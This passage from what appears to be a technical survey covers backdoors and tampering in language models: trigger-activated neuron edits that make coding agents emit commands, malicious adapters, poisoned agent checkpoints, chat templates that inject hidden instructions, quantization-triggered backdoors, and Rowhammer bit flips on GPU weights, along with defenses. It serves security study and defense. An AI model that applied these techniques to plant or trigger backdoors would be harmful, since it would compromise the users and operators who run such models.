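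| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% |

The smaller model has more than 12,000 neurons in that layer alone. The command never appeared in its 2,169 test records without the trigger. Zero cases in 2,169 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.14%, so an agent that handles 10,000 tasks a day could give itself away several times. (The records may also be less varied than real use.)

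A theorem in the paper explains why dormant neurons make good hiding places. Let κ be the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ, between the model's predictions before and after the chosen neurons are switched off. If the layer's inputs allow a clean separation of triggered text from ordinary text, an edit exists that writes the whole command and changes the probability of any set of next tokens on the ordinary text considered by at most

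$$\sqrt{\kappa/2}+\varepsilon$$

on average, with ε as small as the attacker likes. In both models in the table, switching off 128 neurons kept κ below 0.001, which gives a bound of about 2.2 percentage points. The attack needs far fewer neurons than that.

In practice, an edit calculated directly from the theorem's construction could substantially change ordinary predictions. On the Nemotron model, the divergence was 2.8, but training only the edited neurons for a few hundred steps reduced it to 0.002.

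The edited models scored only slightly lower than the original on ordinary benchmarks. On competition mathematics from 2025, the unedited Qwen model solved 61.7% of problems on a single try, and the two edited versions solved 57.5% and 60.4%. On a set of 88 terminal tasks, the original completed 41 and each edited version completed 37. With one attempt per task, that four-task difference could easily be due to chance. An operator who saw only an edited model's scores would have no reason to suspect that it had been edited.

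Agent programs expect commands in different formats, which makes the attack less reliable when the attacker doesn't know which program will run the model. Zeng and colleagues trained one edit of the Qwen model to produce the right format for each program. The attack succeeded in 75% of cases on one program whose format was in training, 26% on another, and 40% on a program whose format was not.

These success rates come from recorded sessions. The test gave the model the correct earlier tokens of the command and checked whether it predicted the next one, so the rates do not show how often a freely running agent would carry out the whole attack. The edit takes little data and computation. It may not take much expertise either, since Claude Code, a coding agent running Opus 4.5, discovered the core idea on its own in February 2026.

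### Malicious fine-tuning

Fine-tuning gives an attacker more freedom than an edit but requires more data and computation. The attacker continues training the model on a mixture of ordinary examples and examples that pair a trigger with the behavior the attacker wants. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) compares the result to a conditional instruction. The instruction can cover a whole kind of behavior, so the attacker doesn't have to specify the output word by word.

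In federated learning, honest clients' later updates can weaken a backdoor. A model tampered with after training gets no such updates, though its owner may fine-tune it again before release. This fine-tuning doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic showed that backdoors they had planted by fine-tuning persisted through additional safety training.

Tampering can also target the company that uses the model next. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) cites earlier work in which an attacker could corrupt a pre-trained model to steal the private data that a customer later used to fine-tune it. The paper itself studies an agent whose weights contain hidden behavior that leaks data through domain-name lookups, the routine queries computers send to find websites.

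The same paper argues that scanners and safer file formats protect only against malicious code that runs when a file loads, and that nothing can distinguish a hidden behavior from any other ability until its trigger appears. The first claim is sound, but the second is too strong, at least for edits like Lazarus, because a scan can detect the rewritten neurons' unusual weights without knowing the trigger.

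### Malicious adapters

Many people who customize a large model never distribute the whole of it. They publish only an adapter, which users load on top of a base model they already have. The most common kind, LoRA, leaves a matrix *W* as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W'=W+BA$$

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. In an adapter of rank 16, *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, so together they contain 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many.

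Such a small file can carry a backdoor because a low rank limits how many directions the change can take, but not how large it is. The moon-landing edit, for example, is a rank-one adapter with (0, 2) as *B* and (0.1, 0.9) as *A*. A LoRA adapter usually applies such changes to many layers, so it can change far more of the model than a single ROME edit can.

The adapter also relies on abilities the base model already has. A coding model can already write a command that deletes files or sends them elsewhere, so the adapter only has to connect a trigger to that ability. Adding a new ability would take a much larger change.

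A company that checks its base model carefully can easily overlook an adapter. The base file's digest still matches the publisher's, and the model's behavior without the adapter is unchanged. Users will run the model with the adapter, and testing the base model alone does not show how the two will behave together. Some detectors examine adapters directly.

An adapter's origin can also be hard to trace, because users often merge it into its base model, or combine it with other adapters, and upload the result as a new model. *Model-as-a-Trojan* notes that backdoored adapters can spread through these merges and re-uploads. Once merged, the adapter is no longer a separate part that can be inspected or removed. Combining adapters may weaken a backdoor, since averaging two equally halves each one's contribution, much as a federated server dilutes one client's update.

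### Poisoned datasets and checkpoints for coding agents

Coding agents are a valuable target because they run commands, often with access to a developer's passwords and source code. In *Trained to betray*, Microsoft security researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can both lead to remote code execution, which lets an outsider run programs on the victim's machine. They place the danger in post-training, the stage that turns a general language model into an assistant or agent.

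With a poisoned checkpoint, the attacker has finished the work before the victim downloads anything. *Kerkoporta* (Syros and colleagues, 2026) builds such checkpoints in two phases, using versions of the open model Qwen3.5 with 4 and 9 billion parameters:

1. A much larger Qwen3.5 model works through coding tasks from a collection of about 15,000. The attacker fine-tunes the smaller model on records of this work, using a LoRA adapter to implant the backdoor.
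2. Reinforcement learning follows on 100 to 200 tasks. Half come from the same collection, and half from a set of longer and harder software-engineering problems.

The combination makes the model take a harmful action when a trigger appears and behave normally otherwise. Syros and colleagues count a backdoor as stealthy only if the agent can still do its normal work, which they test by comparing the tampered model with its clean baseline on two coding benchmarks. They run the models in three agent programs, Claude Code, Codex and Pi. A buyer who chooses a model for its benchmark scores could end up with a tampered one, particularly if the extra training has made it better at coding.

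An attacker can poison a dataset and leave the training to the victim. The attacker publishes records of an agent solving tasks, and a company fine-tunes its own model on them. A few of the records contain the trigger and the harmful action. The attacker may not need to write these records if a teacher agent collects them from live websites. Someone who controls one of those sites can plant instructions that lead the agent to misbehave, and the agent's records will include that behavior.

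A company in this position has a harder time finding the cause. It got its base model from the real publisher, fine-tuned it on its own machines and stored the checkpoint safely, so every file has the correct digest. Comparing the checkpoint with the base model shows changes throughout the weights, but any fine-tuning would produce those. To find the backdoor, the company has to examine the training data or observe the model misbehaving.

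## Tampering through file formats, conversion and quantization

A downloaded model has other parts besides its weights (the parameters). An attacker can leave the weights unchanged and still control what the model does, or what the user's computer does when it loads the model. The table lists these other parts.

| Part of the package | Its job | What an attacker gains by changing it |
|---|---|---|
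| Loading code | Builds the model in memory and reads in the weights | Any program the attacker chooses runs with the user's permissions |
| Architecture | Sets the order of the model's operations | An extra operation can override the output when a trigger appears |
| Tokenizer | Converts text into numbered tokens and back | Swapping two numbers makes "safe" appear where the model chose "unsafe" |
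| Configuration | Records layer sizes, default settings and which code to load | The loader runs the attacker's code instead of the standard code |
| Chat template | Arranges the conversation in the format the model expects | The model receives instructions that the user never sees |

### Pickle and safetensors

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects, and many model files use it. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object, which can include calling a function. Programmers need this to save complicated objects, but an attacker can use it to start a program. The program runs while the file loads, so testing the model's answers afterward is too late to stop it.

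Scanners that search pickle files for dangerous calls miss some of them. heise online's *Hugging Face* describes two malicious models that the hub's checks did not flag, apparently because one scanner failed to recognize the file as a pickle. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a 10.2-kilobyte pickle file that was presented as a language model but contained no weights. Loading it gave an outsider control of the machine. It was downloaded 108 times in three days, and no scanner flagged it. Checking the file's size would have exposed it, because real language models take up gigabytes.

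The safetensors format removes the problem by storing only a description of each tensor (a block of parameters) and the raw numbers. The loader copies the numbers into memory and runs no code from the file. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) points out that the loader also rejects a file whose declared tensors do not fill it exactly, so an attacker cannot append a program to the end.

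Safetensors accepts any values for the weights, however, so a backdoored model loads like any other. It also doesn't protect the other files in the package. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that the security firm JFrog found a model whose configuration file directed the loader to the attacker's Python code. If the user had allowed the repository to supply code, that code ran before the loader read any weights. A second model from the same account had no weights and triggered no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the attacker's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of an outside victim.

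HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (May 2026) described a larger case, in which users ran the loading script themselves. The script came with a fake copy of an OpenAI release and downloaded a program that steals passwords and other data. The fake copy had more than 200,000 downloads and was among the top trending repositories on Hugging Face before the company removed it.

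### Hidden instructions in chat templates

A language model receives a conversation as one stream of tokens, with special markers to show who wrote each part. The chat template is a small program that builds this stream each time the model answers. In GGUF, a popular format for quantized models, the template is stored in the same file as the weights.

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, turned the template into a backdoor. If *T* is the original template, *m* the conversation, and π the attacker's hidden instruction, the altered template produces

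$$T'(m)=\begin{cases}\pi + T(m) & \text{if the latest user message contains the trigger}\\ T(m) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The plus sign means that π comes first, where the operator's instructions normally go. The change takes fewer than ten lines in a template that may have hundreds. The attacker needs only an account for publishing the file, not training data or computing power.

Fogel and colleagues tested 18 models in four inference programs. The trigger cut average accuracy on factual questions from 90% to 15% and made models insert the attacker's web addresses in more than 80% of cases. Performance did not measurably change without the trigger. The backdoor also hijacked agents' tool use and bypassed every prompt-injection defense in the two agent benchmarks. A filter on the user's message cannot catch the hidden instruction because the template adds it afterwards, but limits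 on what an agent may do would still apply.

Templates are much easier to inspect than weights. Fogel and colleagues counted about 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026 but only 3,130 distinct templates, few enough for people to review. Pillar Security's *From Discovery to Large Scale Validation* argues that anyone who reads a template can find the added logic, but few people treat templates as code. Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* warns that a repository can display a clean template online and deliver a different one, so reviewers have to read the template inside the downloaded file.

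A template normally runs in a restricted environment and can only produce text. Cyber Security News reports that the SGLang server rendered some templates without this restriction, a flaw that let a model file run code on the server. A software update can fix such a flaw, but it would not stop a template from adding instructions, because templates are designed to add text.

### The November 2026 scan of Hugging Face

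Düzgün, writing for the security research group Malspark, found altered templates in real attacks. The group scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on November 26, 2026, and found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. The models had 2,428 downloads by the next day.

| Account | Models | Downloads | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mir2k | 2 | 1,946 | A Windows program after the last tensor, and a template that makes the model print a command to start it |
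| timdedid | 3 | 482 | A template that tells agents to download and run a script when a common phrase appears |

Software that runs GGUF models reads only the parts of the file listed in its header. The Windows program came after the last tensor, so the software ignored it and the model still ran normally. The altered template made the model begin every answer with a command. The Windows program ran only if the user, or an agent with enough permissions, executed that command. The program could then steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and mine cryptocurrency.

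In all five models, the harm came from parts of the file other than the weights. Retraining the models would not have removed the cause, and scanning their weights for a backdoor would not have found it. Malspark's repair tool leaves the weights unchanged and rebuilds the file with a new template and no extra bytes.

The Mir2k models also show why checking a repository once is not enough. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the attacker uploaded the models with clean templates and replaced them with malicious ones on November 26. Copies downloaded before then contain the program but not the template that leads users to start it.

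*Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026), an article on the German site KIberblick, provides the best outside confirmation. By November 29, Hugging Face's interface listed all five repositories as disabled. A copy on Ollama, another source of models, was still available with 173 downloads, and its digest matched a malicious file in Malspark's analysis. Cornelißen also objects to the word "victims" in Malspark's headline, because one person can download a file several times or never run it, and nobody knows how many computers the attackers infected.

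The scan looked for suspicious templates and hidden bytes. Neither check would find a backdoor in the weights, so five models in 3.27 million is not an estimate of how many models on the hub are malicious.

### Weights that turn malicious when rounded

Quantization saves memory by rounding each weight to one of a few allowed values. With evenly spaced values and a step of *s*, the stored weight is

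$$\hat w=s\cdot\mathrm{round}(w/s)$$

When quantization rounds weights to the nearest 0.1, every weight from 0.35 up to 0.45 becomes 0.4. An attacker can therefore move a weight anywhere within that interval without changing the quantized model.

Suppose a model writes insecure code whenever the sum of ten particular weights exceeds 3.8. The attacker trains it to write insecure code, which brings each weight to 0.41 and the sum to 4.1. The attacker then lowers each weight to 0.36, so the sum falls to 3.6 and the model writes secure code. When a user quantizes the model, each weight rounds to 0.4, the sum rises to 4.0, and the model writes insecure code again.

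Researchers first tried such attacks on image classifiers. In *Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021), a backdoor on CIFAR-10 photographs worked 9–29% of the time at full precision and 96–100% of the time at 4 bits. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, extended the idea to language models in three steps:

1. The attacker fine-tunes a model to misbehave both before and after quantization.
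2. For each weight, the attacker calculates the interval from *L* to *U* that rounds to the same stored value. The largest weight in each block sets the step, so the attacker keeps it fixed.
3. The attacker trains the full-precision model to behave well, and returns any weight that leaves its interval to the nearest edge.

With learning rate η and loss ℒ on the good examples, each training step in the last stage is

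$$w\leftarrow\mathrm{clip}(w-\eta\nabla_w\mathcal L,\;L,\;U)$$

To cover several quantization methods, the attacker uses only the part of the interval that they share.

This method does not work directly on the most popular GGUF formats, which choose the step and an offset by minimizing the rounding error over a whole block. Changing one weight can alter the rounding of the others, so nobody can calculate exact intervals. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) lets each weight move only between its original value and its stored value. For example, a weight of 0.37 that GGUF stores as 0.40 may take any value between the two. This usually, but not always, keeps the stored value the same.

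The table shows how often an automated checker found no vulnerability in the models' code. The first four rows come from the 2024 paper and the last two from the 2025 paper.

| Model and quantization | Original, full precision | Tampered, full precision | Tampered, quantized |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder 1B, 8-bit | 64.1% | 79.8% | 23.5% |
| StarCoder 3B, 8-bit | 70.5% | 82.6% | 2.8% |
| StarCoder 7B, 8-bit | 78.1% | 77.1% | 12.7% |
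| Phi-2, 8-bit | 78.2% | 98.0% | 18.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GGUF 4-bit | 71.5% | 99.9% | 20.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GGUF 6-bit | 71.5% | 100.0% | 19.0% |

At full precision, all but one of the tampered models wrote safer code than the original, which would make them attractive to a careful user. The attack could also target nine GGUF formats at once with a single Llama model. After quantization, 11–44% of that model's code was secure, depending on the format. Safety training did not prevent the attack. Four instruction-tuned models complied with 75–94% of harmful requests after 4-bit quantization, compared with at most 15% before.

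### Other quantizers, adapters and conversion tools

An attacker who publishes a model cannot be sure how users will quantize it. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues, 2026) describes translation models built to swap "friend" and "enemy" in military messages after 8-bit quantization. One model did this 84% of the time at 8 bits, 46% with one 4-bit method and 5% with two others. A second model's rate fell from 86% at 8 bits to about 5% or 6% with every 4-bit method tested. Choosing a quantization method the attacker did not expect can disable the attack, but a user cannot know in advance whether it will. The messages were synthetic and followed templates, which may have made the swap easier to learn.

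*Widening the Gap*, by Zhan and colleagues, extends the attack to more advanced quantization methods, including GPTQ, AWQ and another family of GGUF formats. The attack inserts a few very large weights, or outliers. For example, if a quantizer has seven positive levels and the largest weight in a block is 0.7, the step is 0.1. Adding a weight of 7 raises the step to 1, and every weight below 0.5 rounds to zero. The attacker can choose which parts of the model quantization will erase by choosing where to insert the outliers.

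An adapter can exploit quantization even when the base model is genuine. The base model's weights *W* are public, so an attacker can calculate the rounding error *Q*(*W*) − *W* for common quantization methods. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*, trained adapters to respond to that error. The adapters gave correct answers with the full-precision base but wrong ones on chosen topics with the quantized base. In one case, a content filter classified requests about a forbidden subject as safe. Training on several quantization methods helped the attack work in settings not used in training.

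The tool that performs the quantization can also be malicious. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) describes a tool that plants a backdoor by choosing whether to round each weight up or down. For example, it might store 0.44 as 0.5. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMQuA*, adapted such attacks to large language models and made the models refuse more than 90% of targeted questions. A signature on the original file does not cover the converted one, but the full-precision model is clean in these attacks, so its owner can quantize it again with a trusted tool.

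### Defenses against quantization attacks

The simplest defense is to test the quantized model that users will run. Egashira and colleagues recommended this in 2024. Li and colleagues propose running the adapter on the same inputs before and after quantizing the base model, and flagging any new errors. Most of these attacks need no trigger beyond quantization, so ordinary questions can reveal them. An attack that also required a rare phrase would be harder to catch.

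Adding random noise to the weights before quantization pushes some of them out of the intervals the attacker chose. For Phi-2 quantized to 8 bits, noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 raised the share of secure code from 18.5% to 97.5% with almost no loss of ability. Noise of 0.0001 raised it only to 32.6%, while noise of 0.01 ruined the model's ability to write code. The right amount differs between models, and a user who does not know what the attack does cannot easily tell when the noise is enough.

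Seo, Park and Park (2026), in *ReQOR*, use the full-precision model as a guide. They run 50 ordinary prompts through the quantized model, and at each layer they compare what the original and the rounded weights produce from the same input *x*:

$$c(x)=(W_{\text{full}}-W_{\text{quantized}})\,x$$

They then find the directions in which these differences are largest and add a small adapter that restores the original output in those directions. The table gives average results against the outlier attack. MMLU tests general knowledge.

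| Defense | Attack success rate | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2% | 63.4% |
| Noise of 0.001 | 58.7% | 62.0% |
| QVec | 65.6% | 62.3% |
| QuantGuard | 69.4% | 63.3% |
| ReQOR, small adapter | 6.9% | 63.6% |
| ReQOR, full adapter | 0.3% | 64.0% |

*Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) introduced QVec, which counteracts the overall shift that quantization causes in the weights. QuantGuard adjusts how each weight is rounded. Both defenses worked well against most of the older attacks, but neither undoes the damage outliers do to the step size.

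In a separate comparison of memory use, the full adapter increased the average size of the quantized models from 2.8 to 4.9 gigabytes, which cancels part of the memory saved by quantization. The small adapter added about 0.1 gigabytes. Seo and colleagues did not test attackers who know about ReQOR and keep the differences small on ordinary prompts. The method also assumes that the full-precision model behaves well, so it would restore any backdoor in that model.

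### Backdoors in the architecture and the compiler

Retraining cannot remove a backdoor that lies outside the weights. Egashira and colleagues (2025) mention that an attacker can put one in the network's architecture or in the compiler, the program that turns the model's operations into machine code for a particular chip.

Suppose an attacker adds a fixed operation to an image classifier. The operation outputs *d* = 1 if a picture contains a certain pattern and *d* = 0 otherwise, and the model adds 1,000*d* to its score for "bird". Retraining the model from scratch replaces every weight, but the operation has no trainable parameters, so the pattern still adds 1,000 to the score. Clean training pictures do not contain the pattern, so *d* is always zero during training and the operation causes no error for training to correct. A reviewer can find the operation by comparing the architecture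 with the published design, if that design is trustworthy.

A malicious compiler can insert the same operation into the machine code. The source weights and architecture stay clean, and the uncompiled model passes every test, even one that includes the trigger. If the owner retrains the model and compiles it again with the same tool, the backdoor returns. Compiling the model with a second, independent tool and comparing the two programs' outputs reveals the backdoor only if the test inputs include the trigger. Otherwise, someone has to inspect the machine code or verify that the compiler is genuine.

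## Changing parameters in the memory of a running system

An operator may confirm that a model file has the approved digest before starting the service. The serving program then copies the parameters from disk to main memory, and from there to the memory of one or more GPUs, the processors that do most of the model's arithmetic. The model uses these copies to compute every answer, and they may stay in memory for weeks. If one of them changes, the file on disk still has the approved digest, so checking the file again would not detect the change.

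Restarting the service usually restores the correct parameters, but not always. Operating systems keep recently read files in main memory, so a restarted program may read the cached copy instead of the one on disk. Lin, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack*, point out that an attacker who corrupts the cached copy once can pass the error to every GPU that loads from it.

### What one flipped bit does

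A 16-bit floating-point number has one sign bit *s*, five exponent bits that form a whole number *e*, and ten fraction bits that form a whole number *f*. For ordinary values, it represents

$$(-1)^s\times 2^{\,e-15}\times\Big(1+\frac{f}{1024}\Big)$$

The exponent bits of 0.5 are 01110, or 14, which represent 2<sup>−1</sup>. If the first exponent bit flips, they become 11110, or 30, and the number becomes 2<sup>15</sup>, or 32,768. Most weights in a neural network are smaller than 1, and the flip multiplies any ordinary weight in that range by 65,536 because it adds 16 to the exponent.

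In an 8-bit integer, the top bit counts as −128 and the others as 64, 32 and so on down to 1. The integer 3 is 00000011, and flipping the top bit gives −128 + 3 = −125. With a quantization step of 0.01, the weight changes from 0.03 to −1.25. A single flip can move an 8-bit weight by at most 128 steps, so the damage is much smaller than in floating point.

| Format | Before | Bit that flips | After |
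|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit floating point | 0.5 | Top exponent bit | 32,768 |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.5 | Sign bit | −0.5 |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.5 | Lowest fraction bit | 0.5005 |
| bfloat16, with eight exponent bits | 0.5 | Top exponent bit | 1.7 × 10<sup>38</sup> |
| 32-bit floating point | 1.5 | Top exponent bit | Not a number |
| 8-bit integer | 3 | Sign bit | −125 |
| 8-bit integer | 3 | Lowest bit | 2 |

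The Groundhog paper wrongly gives the result of the 32-bit example as about 3.1 × 10<sup>38</sup>. The exponent bits of 1.5 are 01111111, so the flip makes them all ones. The format reserves that pattern for infinity and "not a number", and the fraction bits of 1.5 make the result "not a number". Any calculation that uses this value also returns "not a number", so the model usually fails in an obvious way.

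### Rowhammer and the first GPU attack

Computer memory stores each bit as electric charge in a cell and arranges the cells in rows. The charge leaks, so the memory refreshes every row many times a second. Opening a row to read it slightly disturbs the charge in nearby rows. If a program opens the same row often enough between refreshes, a bit in a neighboring row can flip, an effect called Rowhammer. The program doesn't need permission to write to the neighboring row, which may hold another user's data.

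Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, carried out the first Rowhammer attack on the memory of a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA RTX A6000 with 48 gigabytes. They found eight bit flips in four of the card's roughly 384 banks, which are blocks of rows. The most vulnerable cells flipped after about 12,300 openings of a nearby row within one refresh period. The memory has a built-in defense that tracks frequently opened rows and refreshes their neighbors early, but it tracked only 16 rows per bank, so the researchers got past it by opening at least 17. They found no flips on an RTX 3080 or on an A100, a data-center card with a different kind of memory.

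To attack a model, they assumed that the attacker and the victim took turns using the same GPU:

1. The attacker searches their own share of the memory for cells that flip.
2. They release the block that contains one of these cells. The memory manager gives it to the victim's program, which stores weights there.
3. The attacker opens the nearby rows again, and a bit in one of the victim's weights flips.

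The targets were five image classifiers with 16-bit weights. One bit flip cut the accuracy of ResNet50 from 80.26% to 0.08%, which is no better than guessing among 1,000 categories. That was the worst result from 50 random placements of the weights in memory, and trying all 50 took about half an hour. Eight placements were enough to destroy more than 99% of the models' accuracy on average. The attacker didn't need to know the weights, because flipping the top exponent bit does great damage in many of them. Two of the four flips tested hit that bit. The other two hit fraction bits and lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

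### From a flipped bit to the whole machine

In 2026, researchers used Rowhammer to gain control of a GPU's memory, which lets an attacker write any value to any weight. They flipped bits in page tables, which translate a program's memory addresses into physical locations. A flipped bit can redirect one of the attacker's addresses to a different location. If that location holds another page table that controls the attacker's own access, the attacker can rewrite it and reach all of the GPU's memory.

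In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues used this kind of access to read and write the computer's main memory as well. GeForge, a separate attack, does much the same. According to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026), both attacks require the computer's IOMMU to be off, which is the default setting on many systems. The IOMMU is the hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device can reach.

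A third attack works even with the IOMMU on. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) corrupted data that the GPU's driver trusts and gained full administrator control of the computer. They also stole cryptographic keys and language model weights from GPU memory. They reduced model accuracy from as much as 80% to 0% by changing one branch in the instructions of cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic. This left the weights unchanged, so an operator who compared the weights in memory with the approved file would have found no difference.

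An attacker with this access can do more than damage a model. For example, they could apply a rank-one edit in memory without altering any file. None of these teams tried this, but it requires only the ability to write chosen values, which they had.

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) then greatly increased the number of flips. Earlier attacks opened the rows next to the target no more often than the decoy rows used to divert the memory's defense. GPUThor opens the rows next to the target several times as often. The table gives the number of flips with error correction off, and the figures for earlier attacks come from their own papers.

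| Attack | GPU | Flips per bank | Flips per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 2.0 | 16 |
| GeForge | RTX A6000 | 2.2 | 18 |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 5.6 | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | 94.8 | 758 |
| GPUThor | RTX A6000 | 14,311 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor | RTX A5000 | 23,597 | 377,552 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4500 | 4,689 | 75,024 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000 | 4,548 | 72,768 |

The paper's headline figure, up to 500 times as many bit flips as GDDRHammer, comes from comparing an A5000 with an A6000. On the A6000 alone, the increase is about 150-fold.

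### Error correction and separate tenants

NVIDIA mainly recommends turning on error-correcting code (ECC) memory to defend against these attacks. On these cards, ECC appears to store one check byte for every 16 bytes of data. It can correct one flipped bit in each block and detect two. Three or more flips can cause it to "correct" the wrong bit and pass on false data without a warning.

ECC would have corrected all eight of GPUHammer's bit flips. In Lin and colleagues' tests, it slowed machine learning programs by 3–10%, and it takes up about 6% of the memory. Some operators therefore leave it off. GPUBreach found two cloud providers that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC disabled by default.

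GPUThor produces so many flips that some fall in the same block. Among roughly 190,000 flips on the four cards, Lin and colleagues found 387 blocks with two flips and two blocks with three. With ECC turned on in the A6000, they still caused about one uncorrectable error an hour. Each error stops every program on the GPU and forces a reset. If recovery takes 18 minutes, as an earlier study of cloud systems suggests, the GPU is unavailable almost a quarter of the time.

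They also took over the computer with ECC on. One error that flipped three bits went undetected and let them use the GPUBreach method with the IOMMU on. They could also use errors that flipped two bits, because the GPU kept running for about 10 milliseconds after detecting them. This version required the IOMMU to be off. Finding suitable cells took four days, and the attack took less than two minutes. ECC therefore makes an attack slower and easier to notice, but does not rule it out. An administrator can watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors, although the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand.

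The same team found no flips on the cards they tested with HBM, the memory in most data-center GPUs, or on newer cards with the same type of memory as the A6000. The largest language models usually run on HBM cards, so nobody has yet shown that Rowhammer can alter them where they normally run. But these cards aren't proven immune just because known patterns failed on them.

GPUHammer requires the attacker's data and the victim's weights to be in the same memory bank, so isolating customers from each other prevents one from attacking another this way. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature does this by giving each customer separate memory channels, and its confidential computing mode does it by giving a whole GPU to one virtual machine. With either, the operator can no longer fill one customer's idle time or memory with another's work. Isolation also does not stop a malicious program that a customer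 runs on their own machine, the situation GPUThor's takeover assumes.

### Wrecking a language model with a few flips

Research on language models mostly asks which bits an attacker should flip, and leaves the flipping to Rowhammer. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025), in *SBFA*, looked for a single bit that would ruin a model without creating an absurdly large weight. They considered only flips that keep a weight *w* within the normal range of its layer, and scored each weight by

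$$\Big|\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}\Big|\cdot\max_b|\Delta w_b|$$

The first factor measures how strongly the model's error *L* depends on the weight. The second is the largest change a permitted flip *b* can make to the weight. For a weight of 0.5 in a layer whose weights range from −1 to 1, the flip to 32,768 is not allowed, and the sign flip makes the largest permitted change.

In tests on seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, flipping one bit was enough to ruin the model in every case with bfloat16 weights. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, fell from 68% to 0% on a general knowledge test. Guessing would score 25%, so the model had evidently stopped giving usable answers. When the attacker could change only 8-bit weights, one flip worked in 11 of 14 cases. Of the more than 200 billion bits in Qwen3-14B, at least 40 could each ruin the model. A random flip would almost certainly miss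 them, so the attacker needs the full weights to find them.

Almalky, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to remove that requirement in *Invisible Hands*. Their attacker knows only the victim's architecture and searches a public model of the same design. The method finds the layer that most changes the spread of the model's internal values, then looks for large weights that receive strong inputs. Ruining four models with 4-bit weights took between 1 and 24 bit flips, and models with 8-bit weights took at most 16. Flipping the same bits worked across many tasks. But the experiments appear to search and attack the same public models, so they don't test whether those bits would work on a company's privately fine-tuned version.

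### Steering a model takes more

A wrecked model is easy to notice. Making a model give one chosen false answer but otherwise behave normally takes more flips and more knowledge than wrecking it. In *TFL*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026) chose each flip by how much it raised the probability of the false answer and how little it harmed performance on unrelated questions. Making models name the wrong first US president and the wrong highest mountain took 3 or 4 flips in Qwen3-8B, 7 in a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and 13 or 14 in Llama 3.1 8B.

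Plausible false answers took fewer bit flips to insert than implausible ones. In Qwen3-8B, four flips replaced George Washington with William Henry Harrison, a later president, and Everest with Chimborazo. Inserting the unrelated names "Sakiko" and "Mount Anon" took 32 flips, and the model then scored 60% on math problems, compared with 81% after the plausible edit.

The researchers also used Rowhammer to make such flips on a desktop computer with an older type of main memory, where they found about 5.5 million flippable bits. If these were spread evenly over 8 gigabytes, about 84 of the two million 4-kilobyte pages would have a cell that flips in the needed direction at any given position. An attacker can arrange for the weight to be stored in one of those pages. This was not possible on the GPUHammer card, which had only eight known flips. The desktop's memory is too small to hold an 8-billion-parameter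 model at 16 bits per weight, so the test is far from an attack on a model in normal use.

The Groundhog attack raises the cost of running a model by making its answers longer. It targets mixture-of-experts models, in which a small router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. Lin and colleagues found that certain experts are especially active when a model ends its answer. Flipping three bits in the router for each of these experts makes the model avoid them and keep writing. In Mixtral, 111 flips targeting 37 experts made answers in a news classification test about 26 times as long on average, while accuracy fell only from 84% to 80%. In a DeepSeek model, the attack also destroyed most of the accuracy.

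| Attack | Effect | Flips | What the attacker needs | How the researchers made the flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | Wrecks image classifiers | 1 | A shared GPU; no knowledge of the weights | Rowhammer on a GPU |
| SBFA | Wrecks language models | Usually 1 | Full weights | In software |
| Invisible Hands | Wrecks language models | 1–24 | Architecture and a similar public model | In software |
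| Invisible Hands, targeted | Makes the model choose answer C | 2–10 | The above, plus test questions | In software |
| TFL | Gives chosen false answers | 3–14 for plausible ones | Full weights | In software, and Rowhammer on a desktop's main memory |
| Groundhog | Makes answers run on | 3 per expert | Full weights | In software |

An attacker can easily get the full weights of an open model, but would first have to steal those of a private one. GPUBreach showed that weights can be stolen from a vulnerable GPU.

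### Malicious code, firmware and components

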